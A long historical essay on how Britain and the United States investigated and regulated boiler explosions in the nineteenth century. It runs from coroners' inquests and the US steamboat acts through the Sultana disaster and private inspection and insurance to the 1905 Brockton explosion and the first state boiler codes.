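In Britain, a coroner, a local official who held inquests into sudden deaths, was usually in charge of finding out why a factory boiler had exploded. There was no inquest unless someone had died. Bartrip says that until the 1880s there was no other official way to investigate such an explosion.

Coroners drew their juries from whoever was available. Fairbairn told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that jurors did not understand boilers and that most of the witnesses knew even less. The verdict was almost always accidental death. Fairbairn accepted that this might often be correct in law, but it ended the inquiry, and owners frequently took it "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". Juries that did look for a cause could get it badly wrong. In 1866 a Leicester jury blamed exploding gases, a theory the Franklin Institute had rejected thirty years earlier.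 Marten thought the boiler had exploded because the manhole, the opening through which a man climbed in to clean it, had weakened the shell.

A coroner could call an engineer as an expert witness, but nobody had settled who should pay. An act of 1836 provided fees for doctors at inquests but not for engineers. The Board of Trade already investigated explosions on ships and locomotives. It said that factory boilers were a police matter and so the responsibility of the Home Office, which said that they were the Board's.

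Official support for expert investigations was inconsistent. In 1869 an Oxford jury wanted a scientific investigation of a fatal explosion at Sutton Courtenay, but the coroner told them he had no authority to pay for one. The next spring the coroner at Portsmouth asked for an engineer, and the Board of Trade sent its surveyor from Southampton. That October the coroner at Barnstaple made a similar request, but the Home Secretary refused to pay because he had no authority over boiler explosions. A month later Durham magistrates offered to pay for experts themselves if the government endorsed the request. The Home Office replied that it had no power to order this, but suggested calling two experts.

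Private inspection bodies also wanted engineers at inquests. In 1869 the Manchester Steam Users' Association proposed that every coroner should have two engineers unconnected with the works involved. It complained that inquests usually blamed the stoker, and it hoped that better inquests would prevent government inspection. In 1871 a parliamentary committee recommended an investigation of every explosion, whether or not anyone had died, but Parliament did not require this until 1882.

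Yet an inquest could explain an explosion quite well when an engineer was present. Marten found much of his information, especially on early explosions, in inquest records, and he said the reports that eminent engineers wrote for inquests had helped establish the true causes.

### From wreckage to readers

To find out why a boiler had exploded, someone had to keep the broken plates and cut into them. At Aberaman in South Wales, people had watched corrosion eat into two boilers for about eight years and had not thought it dangerous. In 1864 both boilers exploded at the same time. Marten showed fellow engineers a section of the plate that showed how deep the corrosion pits went.

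Finding the cause also took an investigator who knew what to look for, and Marten noted that few people ever had the chance to examine an exploded boiler. Railways had a better arrangement, in which government inspectors investigated locomotive explosions and published their reports with diagrams, which Marten found very valuable. Britain therefore knew how to investigate a boiler explosion properly, but did so mainly for locomotives rather than stationary boilers.

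The findings then had to reach other engineers in a form they could use. Newspapers described the destruction at length but usually left out the boiler's construction, size and working pressure. Private inspection associations published better accounts but withheld the place names, so nobody could match those accounts with other records of the same explosion. Marten asked the Institution of Mechanical Engineers to collect reports, with sketches and small models, so that engineers could consult them as lawyers consult precedents.

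Published explanations of explosions could not help if the people running boilers would not read them. In December 1850 a boy went aboard the steamboat *Knoxville* at New Orleans, selling a pamphlet on the causes of explosions. According to Thomas Haldeman, the captain of a boat docked nearby, the *Knoxville*'s engineer said that he understood his business and had no use for such books. The *Knoxville* blew up the same day. Haldeman was a keen supporter of the safety device that the pamphlet promoted. No one knows whether reading the pamphlet would have saved the boat.

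Some owners kept their opinions even after explosions on their own premises. By 1866 experiments and many accidents had shown that large flues needed strengthening rings to prevent collapse. Marten knew of more than one row of boilers in which flue after flue had collapsed because they had no rings, yet the people responsible still thought rings unnecessary.

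## Steamboat inspection law in the United States

Owners and engineers who ignored advice about boilers might still obey a law if they could lose their licences for breaking it. Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852, each after a run of deadly explosions. Both laws contained remedies that committees had proposed years before.

### The bills that failed

In May 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor and killed 13 people. Unlike most eastern steamboats, it had high-pressure boilers, and a bill in the House of Representatives would have refused papers to any boat that used them. Such boilers were standard on the western rivers, so the bill would have stopped most of the traffic there. The House committee recommended making boilers of copper or wrought iron instead of cast iron, fitting them with two safety valves and testing them under pressure. Bernhardt notes that it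 copied its recommendations word for word from the British parliamentary committee of 1817. The bill failed because the House ran out of time.

The *Helen McGregor* explosion at Memphis in February 1830 killed about 40 people by Bernhardt's count and some 60 by Langlois and colleagues'. It led to the Franklin Institute experiments and, in 1832, to another bill. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw 2008), a history of federal administration, describes the bill, which would have required crews to keep the feed pump running while a boat was at a landing and inspectors to test each boiler every three months at three times its permitted pressure. The usual western boiler, working at 110 psi, would have been tested at 330 psi, and a sound shell with one row of rivets would burst at about 333 psi. Owners would have had to accept much lower working pressures or risk wrecking good boilers.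 The committee doubted that Congress knew enough to prescribe how to build a steamboat, and it did not press its own bill.

Several states passed their own laws, starting with Alabama in 1826, but steamboats crossed state lines. In 1847 a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat that passed through ten states between New Orleans and Pittsburgh.

Historians disagree about why Congress took so long to regulate steamboats. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, ranks doubts about Congress's constitutional power as the most serious obstacle. Mashaw found little evidence of such doubts in the debates and committee reports. The 1832 committee raised the question only briefly, and the debates of 1838 and 1852 barely addressed it. The early bills seem to have failed for more mundane reasons, such as a crowded calendar and a committee's lack of confidence in its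 own rules.

President Andrew Jackson asked for a law in 1833, but a bill failed in the Senate. His successor, Martin Van Buren, asked again, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838. The House had not yet passed it when all four boilers of the *Moselle* burst at once near Cincinnati on 25 April. White writes in *Blood and Steam* (2019) that the *Moselle* was known as the fastest boat on the water and that its captain wanted to defend that reputation against a new rival. One man had left the boat before the explosion in protest at the danger.

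The death toll is uncertain. White gives 81, from an 1856 steamboat directory that he finds slightly sensational, while Langlois and colleagues give 151. *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which implies more than 180 deaths. The 1852 act required captains to keep a passenger list, which the 1838 act had not.

The next day the mayor of Cincinnati held a meeting that called on Congress to act, and the bill became law on 7 July. The bill predated the explosion, which got it through a House that had failed to pass earlier ones.

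### The act of 1838

Under Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, a steamboat owner who needed an inspection applied to the federal district judge. The judge appointed a "skilled and competent" inspector who had no stake in making boilers or engines. The inspector examined the boilers every six months and certified whether, in his opinion, they were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid him five dollars for each inspection. The act did not specify a test, a minimum thickness of iron or a maximum pressure.

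The one firm rule about running a boiler required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down, or face a $200 fine. But opening the valve also let steam escape, which used up water while the feed pump stood idle. The 1832 bill would have kept the pump running, and so came closer to addressing the real danger of low water.

Otherwise Congress relied mainly on punishment. A captain, engineer or pilot whose negligence killed somebody was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit over injuries, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence, and the owner had to prove that he and his crew had not been negligent.

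Mashaw summarises the complaints about the act that Patent Commissioner Edmund Burke collected from customs officers and others for his 1848 study. Many judges lived far from the ports and knew little about the men who applied to be inspectors. The same man was supposed to inspect both hull and boilers, though hardly anyone understood both, so a captain could choose an inspector who knew least about his boat's weak point. He could also look for a lenient inspector in another port. Inspectors competed for the five-dollar fees, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

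The criminal penalties deterred few people. Federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the act's first ten years and won nine convictions, and six of the convicted men later had some or all of their punishment remitted. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Based on figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues, there were about a hundred explosions and nearly 800 deaths on the western rivers alone between 1839 and 1848.

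Burke also heard that the presumption of negligence had driven responsible owners out of the business. That may be exaggerated, because Langlois and colleagues found that few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Insurers did not push owners toward safety either, because by 1842 they had stopped covering steamboats for losses from boiler explosions.

In 1840 the Senate Commerce Committee recommended many of the technical rules that Congress did not adopt until 1852. The committee complained that inspections were too often a formality and called for "compulsory, rigid, scrutinizing inspection" by sworn officers. Steamboat owners petitioned against the existing law that same year, arguing that steamboats were getting safer and that sailing ships killed far more people.

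### The act of 1852

An Encyclopedia.com entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress acted. The death toll looks too high. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply 16 explosions and about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, which would still make it a bad year. The entry may include deaths from other kinds of accident, or rely on newspapers, which Mashaw thinks exaggerated steamboat deaths.

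The act of 30 August 1852 created a federal inspection service for passenger steamers. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors. Under them, each of 25 ports had a hull inspector and a boiler inspector. These local inspectors drew fixed salaries and lost their posts if they took money from an owner. If they refused to pass a boat, they had to give their reasons in writing, and the owner could appeal to the supervising inspector. No other inspectors could examine the boat until the owner had dealt with the objections.

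Every year the boiler inspector gave each high-pressure boiler a hydrostatic test at one and a half times the pressure he would allow in use. Congress set the standard as a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron, which could work at 110 psi and was therefore tested at 165 psi. On the same basis, a boiler 48 inches across with the same plate could work at about 96 psi.

The wording of the act leaves it unclear whether 110 psi was an absolute ceiling, though Langlois and colleagues describe it as one. One clause rates all high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with the standard, which would let a narrower or thicker-walled boiler exceed 110 psi. Another limits the test pressure to 165 psi, which would hold every boiler to 110 psi.

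The test was mild enough that a boiler corroded to half its thickness might pass, but inspectors could reject a boiler for bad material, poor workmanship, unsafe shape or age. They also had to check that the pumps could keep the water four inches above the flues whether or not the boat was moving. An engineer who let the water fall to less than three inches above the flues faced a $100 fine, and at least six months in prison if the boiler then exploded.

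Anyone who overloaded or blocked a safety valve risked a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison. The act let inspectors put one valve beyond the crew's control if they thought safety required it, though Mashaw, like Langlois and colleagues, describes a second, locked valve as compulsory. Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name, the place of manufacture and the quality of the iron. The supervising inspectors often complained of false stamps, which they had no power to prevent.

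Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which the local inspectors renewed each year and could revoke for negligence. Burke had wanted engineers to take a training course and pass a strict examination. He remarked that incompetent doctors killed people one at a time, while incompetent steamboat engineers killed many at once. Congress asked the inspectors only to satisfy themselves about an applicant's "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience".

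The supervising inspectors could write rules as well as enforce them. They first met in October 1852 and had a substantial set of rules ready when the act took effect on the western rivers the following January. Within a year they had issued more detailed limits on pressure for boilers of different diameters. These rules were much closer to a mature code than the 1838 act was, since inspectors could check compliance and the board could revise many of the rules. But ferries, tugs and freight boats stayed under the old law. In 1853 the board asked Congress to bring them under the new act, but Congress had not done so by 1860.

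### Who wanted the law

The act passed by a large majority with support from both parties, although most of its opponents were Democrats. East coast shipowners tended to oppose it, while western owners and many engineers wanted a new inspection system. Cincinnati's engineers had complained in the early 1840s that men with a few weeks' training were taking jobs for low wages and driving out those who knew the work. Licensing would protect passengers from poorly trained men and also protect skilled engineers' pay.

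The act charged each boat $20 to $35 a year, depending on its size, although Langlois and colleagues say that western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and that the act granted this. Under the old law, one hull inspection and two boiler inspections could cost as little as $15. The fees now went to the Treasury, so inspectors no longer depended on boat owners for their pay.

The law helped owners mostly with their crews. Inspectors now did some of the work of choosing engineers, and a careful owner no longer had to compete with one who hired the cheapest man available. In 1853 the supervising inspectors also reported that insurers preferred inspected boats and that passengers were regaining confidence. The inspectors had an interest in saying so, but owners of exempt boats did begin to ask for inspections.

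Owners may also have gained some protection in court. Langlois and colleagues say that Congress removed the presumption of negligence at the owners' request. But the act does not mention the presumption and repeals only the parts of earlier laws that conflicted with the new one, so the presumption may have formally remained in force.

### The quarrel over Evans's safety guard

Engineers who welcomed licences could still object to other parts of the act, such as its requirement for fusible metal on the flues of high-pressure boilers. On the two outside boilers of a row, the metal had to melt at the temperature of steam at the highest working pressure, and on the inner boilers at the temperature of steam at ten pounds more. Steam is about 344°F at 110 psi and about 350°F at 120 psi, so the alloy's makers had to get its melting point right to within a few degrees. If the metal melted at slightly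 too low a temperature, it would release steam from a boiler that was working normally. Congress allowed an extra ten pounds of margin, but only on new boilers.

In 1850, Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor and the son of Oliver Evans, perfected a safety guard that used such an alloy. The guard sounded an alarm when the alloy melted, and it followed Bache's remedy of shielding the alloy from steam pressure. The act did not mention Evans, but in 1854 the supervising inspectors banned boilers in which steam pressed directly on the alloy. Officials came to interpret the law as requiring his guard, and by 1855 the Treasury Department had installed it on hundreds of steamboats.

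Many working engineers hated the guards. Bernhardt found letters and reports in which they called them "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". The engineers said the alloy was defective, resented inventors who wanted a monopoly, and felt the guard took away control of their own machinery. Treasury officials wanted a device that worked without the engineer, to protect against his incompetence or neglect, even though the government also licensed engineers as fit to run a boiler.

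The engineers had a reasonable technical case against the guard. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well, and the Treasury spent heavily on investigating the alloy's weaknesses while defending it against criticism. Some engineers interfered with the guards. In 1859 the government prosecuted one of these engineers in federal court as an example to the rest, but the guard was out of use by the early 1860s. The supervising inspectors usually avoided this kind of trouble with other inventions because they could approve one device without excluding others that did the same job.

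### The *Sultana*

The *Sultana*, which exploded on the Mississippi above Memphis on 27 April 1865, was subject to this inspection system. It was authorised to carry 376 people and was carrying about six times as many.

At Vicksburg, the boilermaker R. G. Taylor wanted to replace the damaged plates of the Sultana's bulging boiler. That would have taken two or three days, and by then other steamboats would have taken the Union prisoners who were waiting to go home. The War Department paid $5 for each enlisted man and $10 for each officer, according to Christopher Klein, writing for History.com. The captain, J. Cass Mason, who was also a part owner, ordered a temporary patch, which took about a day, and promised full repairs at the end of the trip.

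The prisoners were worth at least $10,000 to the boat. *The Sultana Disaster* in *Civil War Monitor*, which draws on two modern histories, gives a total of 2,250 to 2,300 people on board, including 2,015 known prisoners. Reuben Hatch, the Army's chief quartermaster at Vicksburg, oversaw the contracts with steamboats. Klein describes him as willing to take bribes from captains who wanted passengers. The Army had court-martialled him for graft in 1861, but President Lincoln had the charges dropped.

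Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,200 to more than 1,900. US Deadly Events, a website that compiles them, gives its own range as 1,538 to 1,947, and lists 1,238 from an Army report and more than 1,500 from J. J. Witzig, the district's supervising inspector. *Smithsonian Magazine* gives 1,800. *Civil War Monitor* gives 1,700 to 1,750 and reports that rescuers saved about 785 people, at least 200 of whom later died. Subtracting the survivors from the number aboard leaves 1,660 to 1,720 dead, so about 1,700 is the best estimate, though it depends on an approximate count of the people aboard.

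Engineers already knew of the danger before the explosion. Taylor knew that the boiler needed new plates, and the 1852 act had rules for defective boilers and overcrowding. But the act had placed inspectors at 25 ports, and Vicksburg was not one of them. Licensed engineers had a duty to report dangerous defects, yet the *Sultana*'s chief engineer helped Mason persuade Taylor to accept the patch. For each passenger over the limit, the owners could forfeit the fare plus $10, which for an enlisted man came to three times the fare the Army paid. Somebody had to sue to collect the penalty, though, and the Army itself had put the prisoners aboard.

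ASME links the disaster to stricter steamboat inspection standards and to the work that led Congress to pass a unified body of maritime safety laws in 1871.

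## Inspection by steam users and insurers

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers, and in Britain and the United States private organizations were the first to inspect them in significant numbers. An association of steam users began inspections in Manchester in 1855, and insurance companies soon took over most of the work.

### The Manchester association

William Fairbairn, the engineer who had measured the strength of plates and joints, gave evidence at many inquests, which convinced him that regular inspection would catch most bad boilers before they burst. At a Stockport inquest in 1851 he proposed an association to keep registers of boilers, "either under the local authorities or under Government". Two years later he no longer favoured government involvement. Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn* quotes him telling an inquest at Blackburn that manufacturers would much rather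 control their own boilers than have the government interfere.

In 1854 an explosion at Rochdale killed ten people, and the jury urged owners everywhere to arrange thorough and frequent inspections. Fairbairn found an ally in Henry Houldsworth, a leading Manchester cotton spinner. The organisers sent 635 invitations, and 271 steam users had enrolled by the time the organisers formally set up the association on 23 January 1855.

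Firms within 35 miles of Manchester could join the association for £2, plus 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. An inspector visited regularly and wrote a report, giving one copy to the member and keeping one for the association's files. Members could also get advice on saving fuel, which was useful even if they thought their boilers were safe. The rules stressed that inspectors only advised and that owners remained responsible, so a member could keep using a boiler that an inspector had reported as dangerous.

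Fairbairn said openly that he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Bartrip thinks Lancashire mill owners, who were already annoyed with the government's factory inspectors, probably exaggerated how close a law on government boiler inspection was. Parliament did little to bring one about in the 1850s.

### Why insurers took the business

If an inspected boiler burst, the owner bore the whole loss, so some steam users did not join the association. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in Manchester and offered insurance together with inspection. The National Boiler Insurance Company followed in 1864. Robert Longridge, the association's first chief inspector, had left in 1858, according to Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. By 1871 he was writing the annual report of a boiler insurer.

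The association's committee argued that insurance would cause more accidents, because it encouraged a carelessness that ought to be "punished rather than rewarded". This is a fair objection to insurance that covers the whole loss, but boiler policies covered very little. Many owners insured for only about £100, because a policy was the cheapest way to get an inspection. An explosion at Batley in Yorkshire did £3,000 of damage, so an owner with £100 of cover still had good reason to be careful. But Bartrip found that insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not bother to inspect.

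*Boiler Explosions Resolution*, Hansard's record of an 1879 Commons debate, gives the national rate as one explosion a year for every 2,000 boilers. At that rate, claims cost the insurer roughly one shilling a year on a £100 policy and three shillings on a £300 policy. Even if inspection had prevented every explosion, the saving in claims would not have covered its cost. The Manchester association took in about 39 shillings per boiler in 1874, so its members were paying mostly for inspection.

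Competition from insurers still hurt the association, so in 1864 it gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it approved. By 1874 the guarantee covered up to £300 per boiler for damage to the boiler and nearby property from any explosion, but not from fire. Bartrip calls this insurance in all but name, while the association described it as a pledge that its inspections were sound. The association had no shareholders, and its committee worked unpaid. By 1874 it had 768 members and 2,689 boilers.

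### Who stayed outside

Henry Hiller of the National company estimated in 1870 that independent bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers. Estimates of the number at work in Britain ran from 100,000 to 200,000, so at least four boilers in five had no independent inspection.

Owners who paid for inspection tended to be those who already looked after their boilers, which makes the inspectors' safety records hard to interpret. In the 1879 debate Thomas Burt, a miners' leader and MP, reported six explosions in nine years among the National company's boilers, or one for every 7,080 boilers. At the national rate there would have been about 21, so the difference was more than luck, but careful owners must account for some of it. The national rate is also based on the assumption that Britain had 100,000 boilers. If it had 200,000, the national rate was one in 4,000 and the company's boilers were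 less than twice as safe as the average.

Another MP, Staveley Hill, said that the only society with a relevant record claimed, at most, to have cut explosions by about half. Joseph Cowen, who wanted compulsory inspection, claimed more for the Manchester association, saying that none of its boilers had exploded when the owner had followed the inspectors' advice. His claim did not cover boilers whose owners had not followed the advice.

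Owners often ignored inspectors' advice. Inspectors had already pointed out defects before five of the National company's six explosions. Before the only serious one, the inspector had strongly urged the owner to repair the boiler, but the owner had not done so.

The company's chairman, Charles Thompson, told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the company had no power to condemn a boiler and could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of boilers that had stayed in use after his company rejected them, sometimes with disastrous results. Hiller added that most owners disliked stopping production so that an inspector could get inside the boiler. The company then had to give up the customer or settle for examining the outside, which would not show the inspector internal corrosion or grooving.

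### The inquiry of 1870 and 1871

In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill for boiler inspection under Board of Trade rules. Directors of one insurance company travelled to London to lobby against the bill, and its sponsors withdrew it without a debate. The next year the Commons appointed a select committee on boiler explosions. Its chairman, John Hick, also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. Nine of the select committee's members represented Lancashire constituencies, and four were cotton spinners.

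Witnesses offered five solutions. Four would have made inspection compulsory, and they differed over who should run it:

- a body that the government recognised
- district boards under a central board
- local authorities, following Board of Trade rules
- the government itself

The fifth left inspection voluntary and relied on the threat of prosecution or compensation to make owners careful.

The committee preferred voluntary inspection because it thought explosions, especially those that inspection could prevent, were too rare to justify compulsion. Yet boiler explosions killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, while 244 railway passengers died in the same years, and the railways had government inspectors.

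The committee also feared that compulsory inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. Cowen later replied that people had said the same about mines, ships and factories, all of which had become safer under inspection. But the law hardly held boiler owners responsible anyway. Under a doctrine called common employment, an injured worker could not win damages if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. Families could sue over a death under the Fatal Accidents Act, but the engineer John Ravenhill told the committee that he had never heard of anyone using it against a steam user.

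The committee recommended abolishing the doctrine of common employment and making the owner of a burst boiler prove that the cause was beyond his control. These changes would have made the argument from responsibility much stronger. But a bill based on the committee's report failed in 1871 and again in 1872, so most owners still faced neither compulsory inspection nor much liability.

Engineers disagreed about whether boiler inspection should be compulsory. A committee of the British Association, a scientific society, wrote in 1869 that it dreaded government interference with boilers. Two years later the Association's committee supported compulsory periodic inspection. An engineer named Bramwell strongly dissented, because he thought such a requirement would hold back mechanical progress.

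Staveley Hill took that worry further in 1879. He expected timid inspectors to insist on low pressures, which would waste coal and so lead to more deaths in mining, where about ten miners died for every million tons that Britain raised. By his own figure, inspection would have had to waste more than six million tons a year to cause as many deaths as boilers did, which was 62 in an average year. Burt said that marine boilers had worked at 5 to 10 psi before inspection began and that some now worked at 140, which also counted against Staveley Hill's prediction.

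### The act of 1882

The explosion at Batley killed 16 people. The owner had bought the boiler second-hand, used it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure. The coroner's jury called it an accident. MPs protested, the Home Secretary ordered a scientific inquiry, and a court then jailed the owner for a year for manslaughter.

Hugh Mason, who had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association, told this story in the Commons in February 1882, as Hansard records. He was proposing expert inquiries into explosions whether or not anyone had died. The association no longer opposed all legislation. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association minute book 5* lists the proposals for new laws that the association made to the Home Secretary in 1876 and 1880.

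Mason's bill became law that July. Under the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, the owner or user had 24 hours to report an explosion to the Board of Trade or face a fine of up to £20. The Board could choose whether to hold an inquiry. It could send an independent engineer to make a preliminary inquiry, and it could also order a formal investigation in open court before at least two commissioners, including a boiler engineer and a lawyer. The commissioners could enter buildings, summon witnesses, question them under oath and make anyone they summoned pay the costs. The Board had to publish the resulting report.

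The act did not require anyone to inspect a boiler before it exploded. Mason hoped that owners would join an inspection society voluntarily, but an MP named Mac Iver objected that nothing in the bill gave them a reason to. The final act gave them some reason, because a negligent owner might have to pay for the inquiry, and an owner had to state on the report form which society had last inspected or insured the boiler. But both consequences applied only after an explosion.

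The act also did not require a licence to run a boiler. In March 1882 Captain Aylmer, another MP, proposed a clause requiring everyone in charge of a boiler to hold a certificate of competence. He quoted the manager of an engine works, who had written that most drivers of farm engines could not read well enough to understand the pressure and regularly screwed down the safety valves. According to Hansard, Mason replied that the association's engineers had investigated more than a thousand explosions and blamed five out of six on bad construction or on the owner's selfishness and indifference. Joseph Chamberlain, for the government, said the state might have to examine hundreds of thousands of men. Aylmer withdrew the clause.

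Trade unions had wanted certificates more than inspection. They claimed that employers opposed certificates because qualified men would cost more, and that insurers feared selling fewer policies.

The act at first excluded mines and certified steamships. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* extended it to both but still exempted household boilers and those in the Crown's service. Bartrip found that the Board's annual reports described explosions but contained few general lessons. He also notes that deaths had already peaked when the original act passed. Several bills for compulsory inspection or insurance failed in the 1880s, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them.

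### The Hartford company

American insurers began later. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB, dates from 1866, the year after the *Sultana* disaster. Its founders had worked out the idea at a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. They thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and guarantee that the inspector did the job properly.

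The early premiums were 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, with a minimum of $30 a year. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, which Fitch wrote for the company's fiftieth anniversary, gives the example of a factory with two boilers. The owner insured each boiler for $750 and the machinery and buildings for $2,500, or $4,000 in all. He paid $40 a year at 80 psi and as much as $60 at higher pressures. This extra charge for higher pressure lasted until the early 1880s. By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of all premium income. He warned that a company that tried to save on inspection risked a much larger rise in claims.

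The company inspected each boiler before insuring it and required the owner to put it in good repair first. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's results for February 1869. Inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. Twenty-two safety valves carried too much weight. Four boilers were past repair, and their owners were replacing them. When one inspector tapped a corroded plate, his hammer went through it. The company said it often found such boilers in places where the law required yearly inspections, because the official inspectors gave them only a hydrostatic test.

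Hartford Steam Boiler kept a record of the defects its inspectors found and published it, alongside news of explosions, in *The Locomotive*, a monthly journal that its agents gave away. The journal reported 105,187 defects for 1889, of which 8,420 were dangerous. Inspectors condemned 478 boilers that year. The journal also counted 180 boilers, insured or not, that exploded across the country, killing 304 people. It took most of these cases from newspapers, so the count is approximate.

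Such records helped insurers identify the risks. Fitch reports that sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of street railways and power companies, partly because sawmills looked after them badly. But the street railways and power companies cost insurers more than average relative to the premiums they paid.

*The Locomotive* also turned test results into design rules. In February 1890 it discussed flat boiler ends without supporting stays. One formula in use predicted that a certain flat end would burst at 43 psi, but in a test the end held until 280 psi. Another rule fitted the tests well, but only for plates of similar size. The journal concluded that engineers knew too little about flat ends to rely on them, and recommended domed ones.

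The strength of a dome was easier to calculate. Steam at pressure p puts a stress of p × R / (2 × t) on a spherical plate of radius R and thickness t. This is the hoop-stress formula with R in place of the shell's diameter D, so an end of the same thickness as the shell is equally strong when R equals D. For example, the end of a boiler 24 inches across should be part of a sphere of radius 24 inches. The journal printed a table of the correct dome depth for each shell size, so that an inspector could check a dome with a ruler.

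In 1888, after more than twenty years of inspecting boilers, the company drew up general specifications for them, known as the Hartford Standards. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, records that the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the next year as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. Munich Re's *The history of HSB* makes a broader claim, that the standards "quickly became the specifications" for designing, making and maintaining boilers. But a trade association could not force every maker to follow its specifications, and no American society published a full boiler code until ASME did so in 1915.

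Even the company's own inspections had limits. In November 1889 its inspectors visited 9,204 boilers but examined only 3,552 of them inside and out. According to a report reprinted in Farm Collector, a boiler only four years old exploded at an elevator works in Rochester, New York, killing Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the boiler room for about five minutes.

### Who had most to lose

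The owner of a bad boiler could lose the boiler, the building around it and weeks of production if it exploded. But he saved money every day he put off repairs, and the boiler usually didn't explode. Even a boiler ten times as dangerous as the British average, with a one in 200 chance of exploding each year, had a 95 per cent chance of going another ten years without exploding. An owner who ignored an inspector's warning would therefore probably see no explosion and conclude that the inspector had been too cautious.

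An insurer could lose only the sum insured. In 1879 the *Bradford Observer* suggested that insurers that had neglected to inspect a boiler should pay for all the damage it did. That would have given them a stronger reason to inspect, but for much of the century the law treated insurance against harm to the public as contrary to public policy.

Workers risked their lives and had little say. Burt had seen a letter from a weaving factory whose boiler had once exploded at 60 psi. The owner had repaired it, added more looms and put a large weight on the safety valve. When the pressure reached 90 psi, the weavers moved to the far end of the building. The MP Alexander Macdonald told the Commons that if a boiler killed a man, the owner lost his boiler and brickwork, while the widow and orphans went to the workhouse.

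People outside the factory might not know there was a boiler nearby. They paid no subscription or premium, and no inspector reported to them. A boilermaker told the select committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt". One explosion brought down a bobbin factory beside a school while the children were in the playground, burying 25 of them and killing eight. Burt said that a large share of the dead and injured had been outside the buildings where boilers exploded, some of them asleep in bed.

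Liability law slowly moved some of that cost onto owners and insurers. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 gave British workers a better chance of compensation. Union leaders then supported Mason's bill, partly because an expert inquiry could establish whose neglect had caused an explosion. In the United States, the Hartford company's first policies covered only property, but by 1890 it also offered cover for deaths and injuries. Fitch says state compensation laws later helped raise the sums insured from around $5,000 per boiler to several hundred thousand dollars on some policies.

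## Writing the engineering code

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The Hartford company had insured and inspected the boiler since it was new and had reported no defect. Inspection had failed even though, as far as anyone could tell, everyone had done their job. Massachusetts responded with rules for building boilers, and ten years after the explosion American engineers published a national code.

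### The Grover explosion

The Brockton boiler was a cylinder 72 inches across and 17 feet long, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick and 140 tubes that carried hot gas from the fire through the water. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), the Hartford company's own account, it passed a hydrostatic test at 150 psi in the maker's shop in 1891. An inspector who examined the inside on 28 December 1904 judged it perfectly safe. The factory was then running on a larger boiler, and nobody lit a fire under the old one until Sunday 19 March. A few minutes before eight the next morning, a lengthwise seam at the rear gave way. Most of the boiler flew 211 feet. The part of the factory where about 200 people were working collapsed, and fire reached many of them before rescuers could.

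Two ASME histories, *The True Harnessing of Steam* and one on the code itself, date the explosion to Friday 10 March. The insurer's account, published the next month, and Canavan's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) date it to Monday 20 March. In New Zealand, the Gisborne Times printed a cable from New York, dated 21 March, as *Holocaust in America* (1905). The cable's count of 140 bodies was far too high, but its date makes 20 March almost certain.

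The insurer and Canavan agree on 58 deaths, but the insurer counted 117 injured and Canavan gives 150. The insurer's figure is better supported because it dates from within weeks of the explosion, but it seems to cover only people in the part of the factory that collapsed. Canavan's may include neighbours, since the fire also burned down surrounding buildings.

The investigators concluded that the boiler's seam had cracked inside the lap, where a crack does not leak until it gets through the plate or reaches a rivet hole. Low water was not the cause, because the fusible plug had not melted. Canavan blames overwork, because the company had added a fourth floor to a factory whose boiler was meant for three, but heating an extra floor makes a boiler burn more fuel without necessarily raising its pressure.

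J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) records that C. E. Roberts, a Hartford manager, blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". His company had passed the boiler less than three months earlier, so it had an obvious interest in blaming a hidden defect. But five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors, told the inquest that no known test could find such a crack. The company admitted that it had no proof the crack existed in December.

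The district attorney, Asa French, found nobody criminally responsible but said the moral responsibility lay with "the man who devised this particular type of boiler", meaning one with lapped seams. Unlike most British coroners' juries, he blamed the design, which more frequent inspection could not change.

### Massachusetts and the states that followed

W. L. Douglas, the governor of Massachusetts in 1905, was a Brockton shoe manufacturer, but the state did not pass its Act Relating to the Operation and Inspection of Steam Boilers until 1907. Boiler makers objected to "needless government interference", and J.F. Ahern says ASME helped overcome their resistance.

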